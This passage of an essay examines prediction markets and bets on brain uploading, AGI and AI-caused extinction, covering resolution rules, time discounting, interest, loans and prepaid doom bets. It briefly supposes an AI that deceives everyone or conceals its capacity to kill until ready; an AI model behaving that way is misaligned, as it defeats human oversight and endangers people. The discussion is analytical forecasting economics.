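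Andregg responded in an interview with The Verge that uploading has levels and isn't a yes-or-no matter. Preserving Hope objects that by this standard Shiu's 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon used it. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy", and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". The critics have the better case. Joining a brain model to a body is useful work, and the technical post openly states its limits, but very little of what viewers found convincing came from the brain. In any case, a contract that pays either $1 or nothing can't represent a partial upload.

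### If the claim had been about a person

Nobody seems to have had to rule on Eon's claim for a prediction market on fly or mouse emulation, but we can work out how various contracts would have applied to a human equivalent. In that scenario, a company takes a map of one woman's brain, runs it with simulated neurons as simple as Eon's, connects it to an avatar whose walking and conversation come from ready-made software, and then announces that it has uploaded her.

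A contract that paid on the company's announcement would pay immediately. One that relied on credible media reports might pay too, especially if the judge ruled quickly. The Carboncopies Foundation considered Futurism's report on the fly entirely uncritical. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) came only days after its author had described the same news as a spectacular breakthrough.

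The announcement markets on Manifold are stricter because they require ten qualified signatories. But signatories may hold research positions at a "reputable company", so a large enough firm could find all ten among its own staff. (Eon's post credits five people with the work.) The statement must appear in a peer-reviewed journal or come from a reputable research institution, and a judge would have to decide whether the company counted as such an institution. The rules also say that the evidence "should" include data such as memories known only to the original person, and the outcome of the bet could depend on whether "should" means "must".

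Other contracts depend on what experts think. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020) concerns the same worm that Brunton used, and requires an upload "to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists". In an October 2025 copy, 115 forecasters put the chance at 33%. This wording would probably have excluded a claim like Eon's, because so many neuroscientists objected to it, but somebody would still have to decide who counts as "top".

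On a related Metaculus question, ten forecasters gave a median date of 2059 for a digital model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour with at least 90% accuracy. A company that claimed 91% could argue that it had passed such a threshold. Eon's fly would fail the "full range" requirement because it performs only a handful of behaviours, but the percentage alone would give a judge little basis for rejecting the claim.

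A Manifold market on uploading any animal has the wording best suited to judging Eon's claim. Researchers must train an individual animal to behave differently from its peers, scan its brain, and run the scan on a computer, and the simulation must show the learned behaviour. The result must also appear in a peer-reviewed journal, unless academic customs change and another form of validation replaces peer review. A simulation could not pass just because its ready-made body walks well, since the test depends on something that only the trained animal's brain would contain. The market's creator, who says he won't bet on it, confirmed that even a worm would count.

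Eon reported nothing of this kind. The avatar would fail Barnett's tests of memory and personality in much the same way, while Helm-Burger's contract would depend only on the quality of the scan.

### Whether AGI has arrived

AGI contracts could run into the same difficulty. Suppose a contract pays if any AI scores 90% on a specific set of puzzles. A new model scores 60% with the organisers' standard set-up and 95% with a second set-up that includes tools designed by the model's developer.

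If the contract's rules don't specify a test set-up, the ruling depends entirely on which score the judge picks. On Kalshi a member of staff would choose, and on Polymarket the coin holders would. If two traders held the same correct beliefs about the model, one could still lose money to the other.

Naming the set-up in advance would fix that problem but not the larger one, which is that a model could solve every puzzle and still fall well short of people at most other cognitive tasks. Reading the price of a contract on the score as the probability of AGI means counting every pass by a system that falls short of AGI as AGI, which in the formula means a large *f*. Manifold's *AGI When?* avoids this particular dispute because it relies on a Turing test, which no puzzle score would settle.

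### Handing the decision to somebody else

A market's creator can avoid judging whether a milestone has been reached by tying the market to a prize. Manifold's *When will the Aspirational Neuroscience Memory Decoding Prize be won* concerns a $100,000 award for decoding a memory from a static map of a brain, for example by working out a zebra finch's song from the wiring of its brain. The market resolves when the prize body announces a winner. In a March 2026 copy of the market's page, its five traders apparently gave a 59% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

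The prize body has expertise and its own reasons to be careful with $100,000, but the market also depends on its survival. If it dissolves without a successor and without awarding the prize, the market resolves "N/A" and the bets are cancelled. Traders can therefore ignore that possibility, so the price reflects only how likely a win is if the organisation lasts.

A resolution council is more flexible. The creator names a panel of trusted people, who give their best judgment at the deadline. A council could have seen through Eon's video, and it could handle a case that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But traders have to forecast the opinions of its members, who may retire, die or change their minds about what an upload is, and most of the eventual members for a contract that resolves in 2150 haven't been born.

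### Paying forecasters without a ruling

Another approach, reciprocal scoring, needs no judge. Ezra Karger and co-authors proposed it in 2021. Forecasters earn points for predicting what other well-informed forecasters will say, so the organisers can pay out as soon as all the answers are in, even if the question is about 2100. The hope is that the easiest way to predict a group of careful people is to think carefully about the question.

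Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity in which the Forecasting Research Institute used the method. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier questions) and 89 experts. For questions that ran past 2030, each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted the forecasts of both groups. Scores depended on the predictions about other people, so participants had no direct incentive to give honest personal forecasts.

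People who scored well tended to expect less danger. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but the median among the top-scoring fifth was 0.088%. Among AI experts, the median was 3% overall and 0.24% in the top fifth, although that fifth consisted of only five people. If people who are better at predicting others are also better at predicting events, the lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar mentions evidence of such a link over short periods, but it is unclear whether the link holds over long ones.

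Superforecasters did better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their high scores may partly reflect familiarity with how the others in their group think.

Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen applied a related idea to prediction markets. In their self-resolving market, the last forecast takes the place of a ruling. Suppose the question is whether a certain program is an upload of a certain person, and the market opens at 10%. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and can replace the current one. After each forecast, the market closes at random, with a chance of, say, 1 in 20, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.

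When the market closes, each trader's pay depends on whether she moved the forecast towards the final one. If she moved it from *a* to *b* and the market closed at *r*, she receives a fixed stake multiplied by

*r* × ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*))

With a stake of $100, a trader who moves the forecast from 10% to 20% earns $12.55 if the market closes at 30%, but loses $3.67 if later traders push it back to 10% and it closes there. If she had moved the forecast to 30% and the market closed there, she would have earned $15.37. The last few traders receive a flat fee because there are too few later forecasts to judge them by.

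This formula pays a trader the most, on average, if *b* is the closing forecast she expects. If later traders are honest and take account of her forecast along with whatever else they learn, she should expect the closing forecast to match her own current belief, on average, so she does best by reporting that belief. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else tells the truth.

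Other equilibria are possible. If everyone expects the forecast to stay at 10% whatever the evidence, anyone who moves it expects to lose money, so it stays there. Someone with two accounts could push the forecast up with one and support it with the other, hoping that the market closes before anyone pushes it back down. The method can only be as good as the later traders' information. If a market of this kind on the fruit fly had closed within a day of Eon's announcement, traders who believed the video could have made money by betting "yes", and no later ruling would have reversed the payout.

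## How a long wait distorts the price

Even traders who trust the judge have to wait for the ruling, and until then their stakes earn nothing unless the platform pays interest. The forgone interest hardly matters over a weekend, but over ten years it can keep the price far from any trader's estimate of the probability.

### The range where nobody trades

Suppose a trader gives an event a probability *q*, cares only about her expected winnings, and could earn a return of *r* a year elsewhere, for instance from government bonds. A "yes" contract that costs *p* pays her $1 after *T* years if the event happens, so she expects to collect *q* dollars. If she invested the *p* dollars elsewhere, she would have *p*(1 + *r*)^*T* by then. She should therefore buy only if

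*p* < *q* / (1 + *r*)^*T*

A "no" contract costs 1 − *p*, and she expects to collect 1 − *q* from it. The same comparison tells her to bet against the event only if

*p* > 1 − (1 − *q*) / (1 + *r*)^*T*

At any price between the two limits, she does better to leave the market alone.

If traders believe the event has a 10% chance, bonds return 5% a year and the wait is ten years, the limits are about 6% and 45%. A price of 34% falls between them. At that price, a "no" contract costs 66 cents and pays 90 cents on average. That is a gain of 36%, but over ten years it is only 3.2% a year, less than the bonds return. So the price can stay at 34% even if every trader believes 10%. Even someone certain that the event won't happen would earn only 4.2% a year by betting against it, so she would stay out too.

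With these numbers, a ten-year contract can trade at 34% when all traders agree on the probability of the event, whether they put it at 0%, about 55%, or anywhere in between. This is another reason to be wary of the 34% price on Helm-Burger's digitisation market, though that market uses play money, which complicates the calculation.

The gap between the limits is 1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*, whatever probability the trader assigns to the event. It grows quickly with the wait, as the limits for a probability of 10% and a return of 5% show.

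| Wait | Buys "yes" only below | Buys "no" only above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| 5 years | 7.8% | 29.5% |
| 10 years | 6.1% | 44.7% |
| 25 years | 3.0% | 73.4% |

A price is almost meaningless for a contract that runs from 2026 to 2100. At 5% a year, a guaranteed dollar in 2100 is worth less than 3 cents today, but the buyers of "yes" and "no" must together put up a whole dollar for that payout.

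The formula gives the prices that can last, but not how they arise. Someone, perhaps an enthusiast or a person who is joking, first has to put the price at 34%. Sceptics would readily bet against that person in a short market, but would rather hold bonds than do so in a ten-year one.

It also assumes that both sides wait the full ten years. In most milestone markets, "yes" can pay as soon as the event happens, while "no" pays only at the deadline, so the delay costs sceptics more. Either side can sell early if the price moves in its favour, but that requires other traders to move towards its view.

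*Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* makes a similar calculation for Long Bets, where every bet is at even odds. It assumes that the stakes grow by 3% a year while the stock market returns 7%. To do better than investing the money and donating it later, a bettor needs a 54% chance of winning a two-year bet and a 73% chance of winning a ten-year one. For bets longer than about 18 years, even a certain win yields less than investing.

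### Why prices drift towards 50%

The range for a belief of 10% extends 35 points above it and only 4 points below. Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, traced this lopsidedness to the money each side has at risk. At a price of 0.20, someone who puts the probability at 22% pays 20 cents for a "Yes" contract she values at 22, an expected gain of 10%. Someone who puts it at 18% is just as far from the price, but she pays 80 cents for a "No" contract she values at 82, an expected gain of only 2.5%. If both could earn 8% elsewhere before the contract resolves, only the first will trade.

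Sceptics therefore drop out of markets priced below 50% sooner than believers do, and the price rises towards 50% until the two sides balance again. Above 50%, the "no" contract is cheaper, so believers drop out first and the price falls towards 50%.

The imbalance is worst for long shots. At a price of 2%, a "no" buyer ties up 98 cents for every 2 cents from a "yes" buyer. blackdiamand's *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* gives the example of a Manifold market on UFOs, where the person tying up the larger sum is usually a skilled trader who has better uses for it.

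Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, reached the same conclusion in a different way. Their traders resemble Manski's all-or-nothing bettors but are impatient, so a dollar at resolution is worth only 1/*b* of a dollar today to them, where *b* is greater than 1. At a price *p*, anyone whose belief lies between 1 − (1 − *p*)*b* and *pb* doesn't trade.

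If *b* is 1.1 and the price is 0.80, people who put the probability between 78% and 88% don't trade. That range extends eight points above the price and two points below it. If beliefs follow a typical single-peaked distribution, the market loses more potential buyers than sellers, and the price falls. At a price of 0.20, the range runs from 12% to 22%, so the market loses more sellers and the price rises.

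If *b* equals (1 + *r*)^*T*, Page and Clemen's limits are the same as those in the bond example. According to Maresca, the two theories differ in why traders dislike waiting. Antweiler's traders give up the return on other investments, which a platform could in principle pay them. Page and Clemen's traders prefer to have their money sooner. They may want to gamble with it again next week, and a bank's rate of interest may not be enough to persuade them to wait.

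### Prices on Intrade

Page and Clemen checked their prediction against records from Intrade, a real-money exchange. After dropping markets with very little trading, they had 512,612 transactions from 1,787 markets that opened between 2002 and 2007. For each price, they estimated how often events trading at that price happened. They treated linked markets, such as those on rival candidates for one Senate seat, as a single group because only one candidate could win.

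Events priced at 0.20 happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 0.80 happened 87.4% of the time. Prices were too close to 50%, as the theory predicts. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Page and Clemen couldn't explain this larger error, but they wondered whether more people were trying to manipulate those prices. The distortion was stronger when a contract had more than 100 days to run.

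A crude strategy of buying everything priced above 50 cents and betting against everything below returned 9.55% on average when tested on the later half of the markets. But a trader who discounted the future at 25% a year would have gained nothing, so only someone fairly patient had reason to correct the mispricing.

One result from Intrade doesn't fit this theory. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody who cares only about money should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it wins a year from now, since even a certain win would earn less than a savings account. Intrade's customers paid more anyway, and prices close to 0 or 1 were fairly accurate. Page and Clemen suggest that these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to send a message through the price. The theory is therefore less well supported for very unlikely events, which include many of the technology milestones that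 people bet on.

The average market in the Intrade data lasted 205 days and the longest 649. The data therefore support the direction of the distortion in a ten-year market, but we can't use them to estimate its size.

### A market of language models

On a real exchange, the cost of waiting is hard to separate from everything else that changes as an event approaches, such as how much people know. Maresca tried to isolate it by simulating markets in which the traders were copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2.

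Each market had ten traders with $10,000 apiece. The event's true probability, which the traders didn't know, was either 5% or 95%. Each trader privately saw 200 random draws at that probability, enough to put most estimates within about three percentage points of the true value. In one transcript, a trader that saw 12 successes estimated 6.4%, then offered 90 and 88 cents for "no" contracts and 4 cents for "yes".

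After ten rounds of trading, the models could invest their remaining cash. In half of the markets the event would resolve in four days, so other investments earned almost nothing. In the other half it would resolve in two years, during which a safe investment returned 8% and a risky one 20% on average. Maresca also varied whether contracts earned the safe rate of interest. Each of the four combinations had 100 markets.

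| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of final price (points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Value of trades per market | $135,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 | $157,000 |

Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 points to the average error. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model had predicted a bias of about 6 points. Interest reduced the extra error to 0.12 points and raised the share of wealth that traders kept in contracts from 17% to 62%.

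The small error is consistent with the no-trade range. A trader who thinks the probability is 5% and can earn 8% elsewhere over the two years would stay out at any price from about 4.6% to 12%. The extended model put the price at 11.5%, almost at the top of that range, while the simulated prices stayed much nearer the truth, possibly because all ten traders began with good estimates and set the first prices themselves. A long wait removes the incentive to correct a bad price but doesn't itself make the price wrong. If an enthusiast set the first price too high, the same wait would let the error persist.

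Maresca offers another explanation for the difference from earlier work: distant events on a real exchange are more uncertain. But uncertainty alone wouldn't make events priced at 20% happen only 15% of the time. Maresca also credits Page and Clemen with finding errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points in contracts with over 100 days left, which looks like a misreading. In Page and Clemen's text, 4.7 points is the error at a price of 0.20 for all contracts, regardless of time left, and 10.9 is the percentage of political events at that price that happened.

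The result on accuracy is also fragile. It uses the last traded price, and when Maresca instead used the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers, the effect of the wait on final prices fell to 0.40 points, which could be due to chance. The benefit of interest was also no longer statistically significant. The effect on participation is much larger and more convincing. It could matter in its own right, since Maresca cites evidence that thin markets are easier to manipulate.

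Language models may not respond to a long wait as people do, and these models had only one market to trade in. Maresca had already excluded cautious traders because, in trial runs, they put nearly all their money in the other investments. The two-year wait was only described in the instructions, so no news arrived and nobody could sell later.

Two years is also short for a technology milestone. With a safe return of 4% a year, the no-trade range is 7.5 points wide after two years and 32 points wide after ten. Maresca's finding that the problem may be overstated is therefore reassuring for a market on the next election, but it is weak evidence about a market on brain digitisation.

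### Interest on real money

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as cash in October 2024, at 4.05% a year. By 2026 it was paying 3.50% to American users with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket introduced its version in September 2025, according to Maresca.

In the ten-year example, suppose the platform pays 4% and the trader uses the interest to buy more of the same contracts at an unchanged price. One contract becomes 1.04^10, or about 1.48, by the time the market resolves. Her alternative still pays 5%, so the (1 + *r*)^*T* in the formula becomes (1.05/1.04)^10, or about 1.10. The range shrinks from 6–45% to about 9–18%. A price of 34% would now fall outside it, and traders who believe 10% could profit by betting against that price.

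In practice, platforms pay the interest in cash. If the trader invests that cash at 5% and the price stays the same, the range is 9% to 20%, so the difference is small. Price changes matter more, because the interest depends on the contracts' current value. Maresca gives the example of someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents. If the price falls to 25 cents, she earns interest on $250, although she paid $500. Platforms can also change the rate at any time, so the rate Kalshi will pay in 2035 is unknown.

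The assumed 5% return is the bigger simplification. A trader whose alternative is the stock market might expect 10% a year, as Maresca assumes for the risky investment. Even with 4% interest from the platform, her range would run from 6% to 49%, slightly wider than the bond investor's range without interest. Intrade paid a bank's rate on balances above $20,000, and its long-run prices were still distorted. Page and Clemen point out that good traders give up more than bank interest. Someone who can make five trades a year at a 2% profit each gives up over 10% a year by locking her money away.

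Antweiler proposed a more ambitious remedy, with the operator investing traders' cash in a diversified portfolio suited to each trader's risk tolerance. Warren Buffett did something like this for his ten-year bet that an index of American shares would beat a selection of hedge funds. According to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the original $640,000 went into a US Treasury bond and later into shares of his company, Berkshire Hathaway.

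Not every contract earns interest, either. Polymarket's *What are we doing?* says the 4% is meant to keep long-term prices accurate, but a March 2026 copy lists only 13 eligible events. All are political, and none runs beyond the 2028 American presidential election, so a contract on mind uploading would earn no interest.

### Loans on play money

Traders can't buy bonds with mana, so when they tie it up in a long Manifold market, they give up whatever else they could do with it on the site. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), a post by a Manifold user, argues that good bettors give up the profit from other bets. A trader with about 121,000 mana, commenting on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), reported making around 4,000 a month, or roughly 40% a year. If he believed an event had a 10% chance and could keep earning 40%, he would ignore a ten-year contract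 on it at any price between 0.4% and 97%.

Manifold's main answer has been to lend traders their own stakes back. Zero Expectation's *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* describes a version in which the site returned 1% of the remaining stake each day, without interest, and collected the debt when the market resolved. Its example is a bet of 100 mana on a coin flip that resolves in a week, made by someone who values mana 1% less for each day she has to wait. Loans barely help in this example, raising the bet's value to her from −6.8 mana to −6.6, while paying her 1 mana of interest a day instead would raise it to −0.07.

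But free loans have more effect over periods longer than a week. After 100 days the trader has 63% of her stake back, and after a year 97%. If she could otherwise earn 5% a year, the loans would shrink the ten-year range for a belief of 10% to between 9.8% and 11.9%, which is narrower than the range with 4% interest. Free loans solve most of the problem for a long bet if the trader can keep borrowing.

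Under the rules Manifold posted in January 2026, a trader's loans can't exceed her net worth, and her loans on a single market can't exceed 5% of it. Once she reaches the overall limit, she again can't use the mana she puts into a distant market for other trades. Free daily loans remain, but borrowing on demand costs 0.03% a day, almost 12% a year if it compounds, and commenters found that it requires a paid subscription. At that rate, someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening wouldn't trade a ten-year contract on it at any price between 3% and 70%. One trader replied, "I guess I'll just stop trading long-term." Manifold warned that it would probably change the rules again within a week.

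Manifold also tried paying 5% a year on open positions but soon stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest. One user had announced a plan to open a market called "resolves YES" and keep mana there to earn interest. Kalshi is less vulnerable to this trick because it pays the same rate on idle cash, so moving money into a fake market earns no extra interest. Manifold would have to create new mana to pay the interest, which would reduce the value of everyone else's.

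Another commenter doubted that small differences in expected profit deter many people. He thought the problem with distant questions is that traders get no feedback or reward for years and may wonder whether Manifold will still exist in 2029. He may be right about Helm-Burger's market. Free loans seem to have been available in mid-2025, when the market stood at 34%, so the delay alone doesn't explain the price well. The market was so small that a trader with 121,000 mana could have moved the price a long way if he had thought it worth the trouble.

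## How catastrophe and abundance change what a bet is worth

Comparing a bet with a bond assumes that a dollar is equally useful to the winner in every future. That is reasonable for a bet on an election, but a bet on AI might pay out when everyone is already rich, or be settled when no one is alive to collect.

Consider three classes of future. In stagnation, AI progress stalls. In transformation, AI changes the economy radically. In catastrophe, civilisation collapses or humanity dies out. Suppose a trader gives them probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, and an extra dollar would be worth *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ to her in each. If she pays *p* dollars for a contract on stagnation, she gives up money that she would otherwise have had in all three futures, which costs her *p* × (*q*₁*m*₁ + *q*₂*m*₂ + *q*₃*m*₃) on average. In return she gets a dollar if AI stagnates, worth *q*₁*m*₁ on average. The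 cost and the benefit are equal when

*p* = *q*₁*m*₁ / (*q*₁*m*₁ + *q*₂*m*₂ + *q*₃*m*₃)

If all traders share her views, the price will be the probability of stagnation times what money is worth in that future, divided by the sum of the same product across all three futures. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Future | Probability | Worth of a dollar | Product | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
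| Stagnation | 30% | 1 | 0.300 | 69% |
| Transformation | 55% | 0.25 | 0.1375 | 31% |
| Catastrophe | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Every trader thinks transformation is nearly twice as likely as stagnation, but a bet on stagnation trades at more than double the price of a bet on transformation. Anyone who reads the 69% price of the stagnation bet as a probability will badly overestimate the chance that AI stalls.

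A reader who knows what money is worth in each future can partly correct the distortion by dividing each price by that worth. The 69% stays the same and the 31% becomes about 126%, which gives the correct ratio of stagnation to transformation, 35 to 65. But the reader can't recover the chance of catastrophe from the prices, because all three prices would stay the same if every trader put catastrophe at 90% and reduced the other two chances in proportion.

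### What money is worth after a transformation

A value of 0.25 fits someone with logarithmic utility who expects a transformation to make her four times as rich, because an extra dollar would then be worth a quarter as much to her. If she expected to be 20 times as rich, the value would be 0.05 and a bet on stagnation would trade at 92%.

Someone who lives on wages and owns no shares might expect the opposite. If AI takes her job and halves her wealth, a dollar is worth twice as much to her. In a market made up of people like her, stagnation would trade at 21% and transformation at 79%, because they would pay more than the odds justify to insure themselves against transformation. In a mixed market the price would be somewhere in between, probably closer to the price people with capital would set, since they have more money to bet.

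Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has a bet of this kind with the economist Bryan Caplan. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI changes the world economy dramatically by the end of 2044, for better or worse. For example, he wins if real gross world product reaches at least four times an earlier level. If his own wealth grew as much, and he had logarithmic utility, the $5,000 would be worth only as much to him as $1,250 would be without the boom. If the change were for the worse, the $5,000 might be worth far more to him than it would be without the change.

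People who bet for reputation may care less about how rich they will be. If a record of good predictions is worth as much after a transformation as it is under stagnation, the prices in the example become 35% and 65%. Manifold's play-money prices may therefore be less distorted in this way than real-money prices.

Expecting catastrophe or abundance can also keep people from betting at all. With the numbers in the table, a dollar put away until the contract resolves is worth 44 cents on average, so a trader who believes them would rather spend it today. A commenter on the blog Strange Loop Canon similarly argues that if AGI will either kill everyone suddenly or make everyone rich, people should stop saving for retirement and borrow as much as they can. If people who expect these outcomes stay out of long-term markets, the remaining traders will disproportionately expect stagnation.

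### Contracts on extinction

A "yes" contract on human extinction pays only when its holders are dead, so by the formula its price should be zero, however likely extinction is. The "no" contract pays in every future where money is any use, so buying it is in effect buying a bond. In a ten-year market, a trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere should buy "no" only when extinction trades above 39%. Below that, nobody has a financial reason to buy either contract and hold it to the end, so the price can be anywhere between 0 and 39% whatever traders believe.

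A trader might still buy "yes" to sell it later at a higher price. Strange Loop Canon argues that a trader who expects the public to become alarmed before a catastrophe can profit from that alarm, for example by buying options that pay when share prices fall. She may run out of money while she waits. The blog concedes that she has no bet available if she expects AI to kill everyone without warning. Some people worried about AI have bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, but those shares pay off if AI becomes important, whether or not it becomes deadly.

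Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several Manifold markets on the subject. A commenter there points out that traders in many of them can't benefit from a "yes", and calls them "mana-weighted polls". The commenter's example is a market on how AI will kill everyone, if it does. Two of the listed markets avoid the problem by asking whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of extinction, will claim to be more than 50% or 90% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. Those contracts can pay out while traders still have time to spend the money, although they measure Yudkowsky's opinion.

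Another approach is to bet on smaller disasters, since most people would survive to collect on one that killed ten million. Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, offers markets on a range of death tolls caused by AI to show how quickly the price falls as the toll rises. But extrapolating from these prices to extinction is risky, because an AI capable of killing everyone might have good reason to kill nobody until it was ready.

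Scored platforms have the same difficulty with extinction. Suppose a platform uses the football contest's scoring formula, and a forecaster believes extinction has a 15% chance. If she could receive her score in every future, she would expect 49 points for honestly saying 15% and 40 for saying 0%. But nobody will be around to lose points after an extinction. If she counts only the points from futures without one, she expects more for understating the risk, with 85 points for saying 0% and 77 for saying 15%.

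In the example with three futures, forecasters who want to maximise points would report 0% for catastrophe, 35% for stagnation and 65% for transformation. Using points removes the bias towards stagnation if rich people value them as much as poor people do, but forecasters still have an incentive to ignore extinction. Reciprocal scoring avoids that incentive because the organisers can pay everyone straight away.

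### Bets paid in advance

In 2012 Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a way to bet on the end of the world. *Betting on bad futures* explains it with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice thinks the world will end in a year, so Bob pays her now and she has a year to enjoy the money. If the world still exists after that year, she pays him back and adds something extra.

Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), he paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that isn't aligned with human interests has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

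The terms favour Caplan in several ways. He wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would owe him $200 even if AI had killed all but a few thousand people. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. If everything looks normal on the day the bet is settled, the world counts as having survived, even if a hidden AI is deceiving everyone. Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect if it ended.

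If Yudkowsky values a dollar equally in 2017 and 2030, he breaks even when the chance of having to repay is one half. The bet lasts about 13 years, so if the chance of doom is *d* in each year, the break-even point is

(1 − *d*)^13 = 1/2

which gives *d* of about 5.2% a year. If he prefers having money sooner and discounts later dollars by 2% a year, the figure falls to about 3.3%.

Greg Colbourn, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone soon, has made two similar bets on much harsher terms. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes paying €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo or a charity of his choice €20,000, adjusted for inflation. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, posted on his blog *Bet On It* on 21 April, Caplan (2026) reports paying Colbourn $250.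 Colbourn must pay him back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030.

| Bet | Paid in advance | Owed if the world survives | Length | Break-even chance of doom per year | Equivalent interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 17% | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 3.7 years | 17% | 21% |

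Interest rates in the table are after inflation, and the break-even chances treat a dollar now and a dollar later as equally valuable.

Yudkowsky warned that the bet did not "necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", so we can't conclude from it that he believed in a 5% yearly chance of doom. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one of them against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan kept winning his. He was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

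### A loan under another name

The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on Caplan's post, asked how the bet differed from any other loan. If the world ends, nobody will have to repay a mortgage either. This comparison undermines prepaid bets as a measure of belief.

Suppose a believer in doom has $100 in savings that would otherwise grow by 2% a year after inflation. If she spends it in 2017 and the world survives, she will be about $129 poorer in 2030. If she instead takes Caplan's $100 and spends that, she will be $200 poorer. Either way, she has $100 to spend and the cost disappears if the world ends, so spending her own savings is better at any probability of doom. The prepaid bet makes sense only if she has no savings to spend and can't borrow at less than 5.5% a year.

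Caplan's side of the bet reveals no more about how likely he thinks doom is. If he would otherwise have saved the $100 until 2030, he gets nothing from it after a doomsday whether he bets or not. He should therefore compare the $200 only with what the $100 would have grown to if the world survives, so he could rationally make the bet even if he thought doom was 90% likely. Caplan came close to saying this when he called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

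Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Grilo's post, told Colbourn that he could do better by borrowing €10,000, giving it to PauseAI and repaying about €15,000 in four years. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that a loan secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year, a rate that could rise. He also wanted to show publicly that he took the danger seriously, which an ordinary loan wouldn't do.

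Lenders also risk not being repaid. A person who expects to be dead by 2030 has little reason to save for a debt due then, and one of Caplan's readers suggested that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor might depend on how strongly he believed in doom. Grilo tried to allow for this risk. Global shares have returned about 5% a year after inflation, so if he had invested in them instead, he would expect his money to grow by a factor of 1.20 over 3.67 years (1.05^3.67). Since the bet doubles his money, he needs to receive at least 60% of what Colbourn owes, on average, and he expected to receive 90%.

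Collateral would protect the lender but could make the bet useless to the borrower. If Colbourn locked away €20,000 to guarantee repayment, he would have less to spend before a catastrophe than if he had never bet. He had also heard that a contract using his house as security probably wouldn't be enforceable. He preferred to rely on his reputation, which he said he valued more than the money.

The value of the bet to someone who expects doom also depends on what they can do with the cash. Extra personal spending is poor compensation for the end of the world, and many people worried about AI already have enough money for that. Colbourn's answer was that PauseAI could use €10,000 in 2024 far better than twice as much at the end of 2027. If the chance of survival is one half, he gains from the bet whenever a euro is worth more to him in 2024 than at the end of 2027. That is a good answer for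 someone who thinks campaigning can prevent extinction. But it also means he could sensibly accept the same terms with a much lower estimate of doom if he valued early campaigning enough.

Colbourn also expected his high-risk investments to more than double if the world survived. If he was right, a loan at 21% was cheap even in a safe world, which is another reason not to infer a probability from his accepting the bet. He separately stated some probabilities, including a 90% chance of doom if AGI arrives, which are more informative than the bet.

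Caplan says that he has never met a believer in doom who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is too strong for people with moderate fears. Consider someone with logarithmic utility who divides her money between today and 13 years from now, with real interest at 2%. If she gives the world an 80% chance of surviving, she should spend about 3% less today than she plans to spend later, because the interest slightly outweighs the danger. With a 50% chance of survival she should spend about 55% more today. Caplan's point has some force against people who are that pessimistic, but they would have to find willing lenders. (What would happen to interest rates if many people tried this is a separate question.)

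In 2008, another of Caplan's readers paid Yudkowsky $10. Yudkowsky will owe the reader $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned and it doesn't destroy the world. Ignoring interest, the reader breaks even if there is a 1% chance of this happening. The reader can win only if Yudkowsky's prediction has been tested, whereas Caplan could win his own bet because nobody had built a superintelligence.

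### Five worlds

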